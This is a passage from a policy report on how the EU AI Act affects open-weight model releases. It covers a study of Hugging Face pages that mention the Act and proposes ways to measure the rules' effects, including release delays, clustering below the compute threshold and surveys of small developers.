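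To see how the wider open-model community was reacting, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched the description pages of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. Only 1,394 pages, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act. Most of those contained a short statement that the project complied or that users were responsible for complying, with little explanation of how.

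A few owners argued that the Act did not apply to them. One cited the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP as though it were a limit in the Act itself. That owner may well have been right that the Act did not apply, but the mistake shows how hard it is to work out one's duties without legal help.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large compliance gap that needs immediate action, and suggest that Hugging Face check projects automatically and provide templates. The templates would be useful, but the finding does not show that millions of projects are breaking the law. Most are probably small models, lightly fine-tuned versions or hobby projects with no duties as general-purpose models. A developer can also comply without mentioning the Act on the description page.

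Users have rarely reported each other for violating the Act. The study found 15 discussions that alleged violations, and a single user started ten of them. Other users reported that person for spam in three of the discussions.

### How to measure the effect of the rules

No study separates the effect of these rules on open releases from the effect of business decisions. Researchers could begin to do so by recording the licence and training compute of every major open-weight release since 2023, and the date people in the EU, the UK and the United States could first download it. If delays in the EU became longer than in the UK after August 2025, the AI Act would be a more likely cause than privacy law, which is similar in both places. Comparing Meta and Google with smaller developers would help rule out the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms.

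If the safety duties discourage developers, unusually many new open models should fall just below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and unusually few just above it. Public estimates of training compute may be too rough to show this, but the Commission could ask developers for exact figures and publish anonymous totals.

A survey would be the best way to measure the burden on small developers. It should cover how many hours they spent on the copyright policy and summary, what they paid for legal advice, and whether they dropped or delayed a release. It also has to include people who never published their models, for example by contacting everyone who received publicly funded computing time for training. If most developers completed the documents within a week and hardly any abandoned a release, there would be little reason to widen the exemption. If many gave up because they could not afford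 legal advice, the Commission should consider a simpler summary for small non-profit developers.
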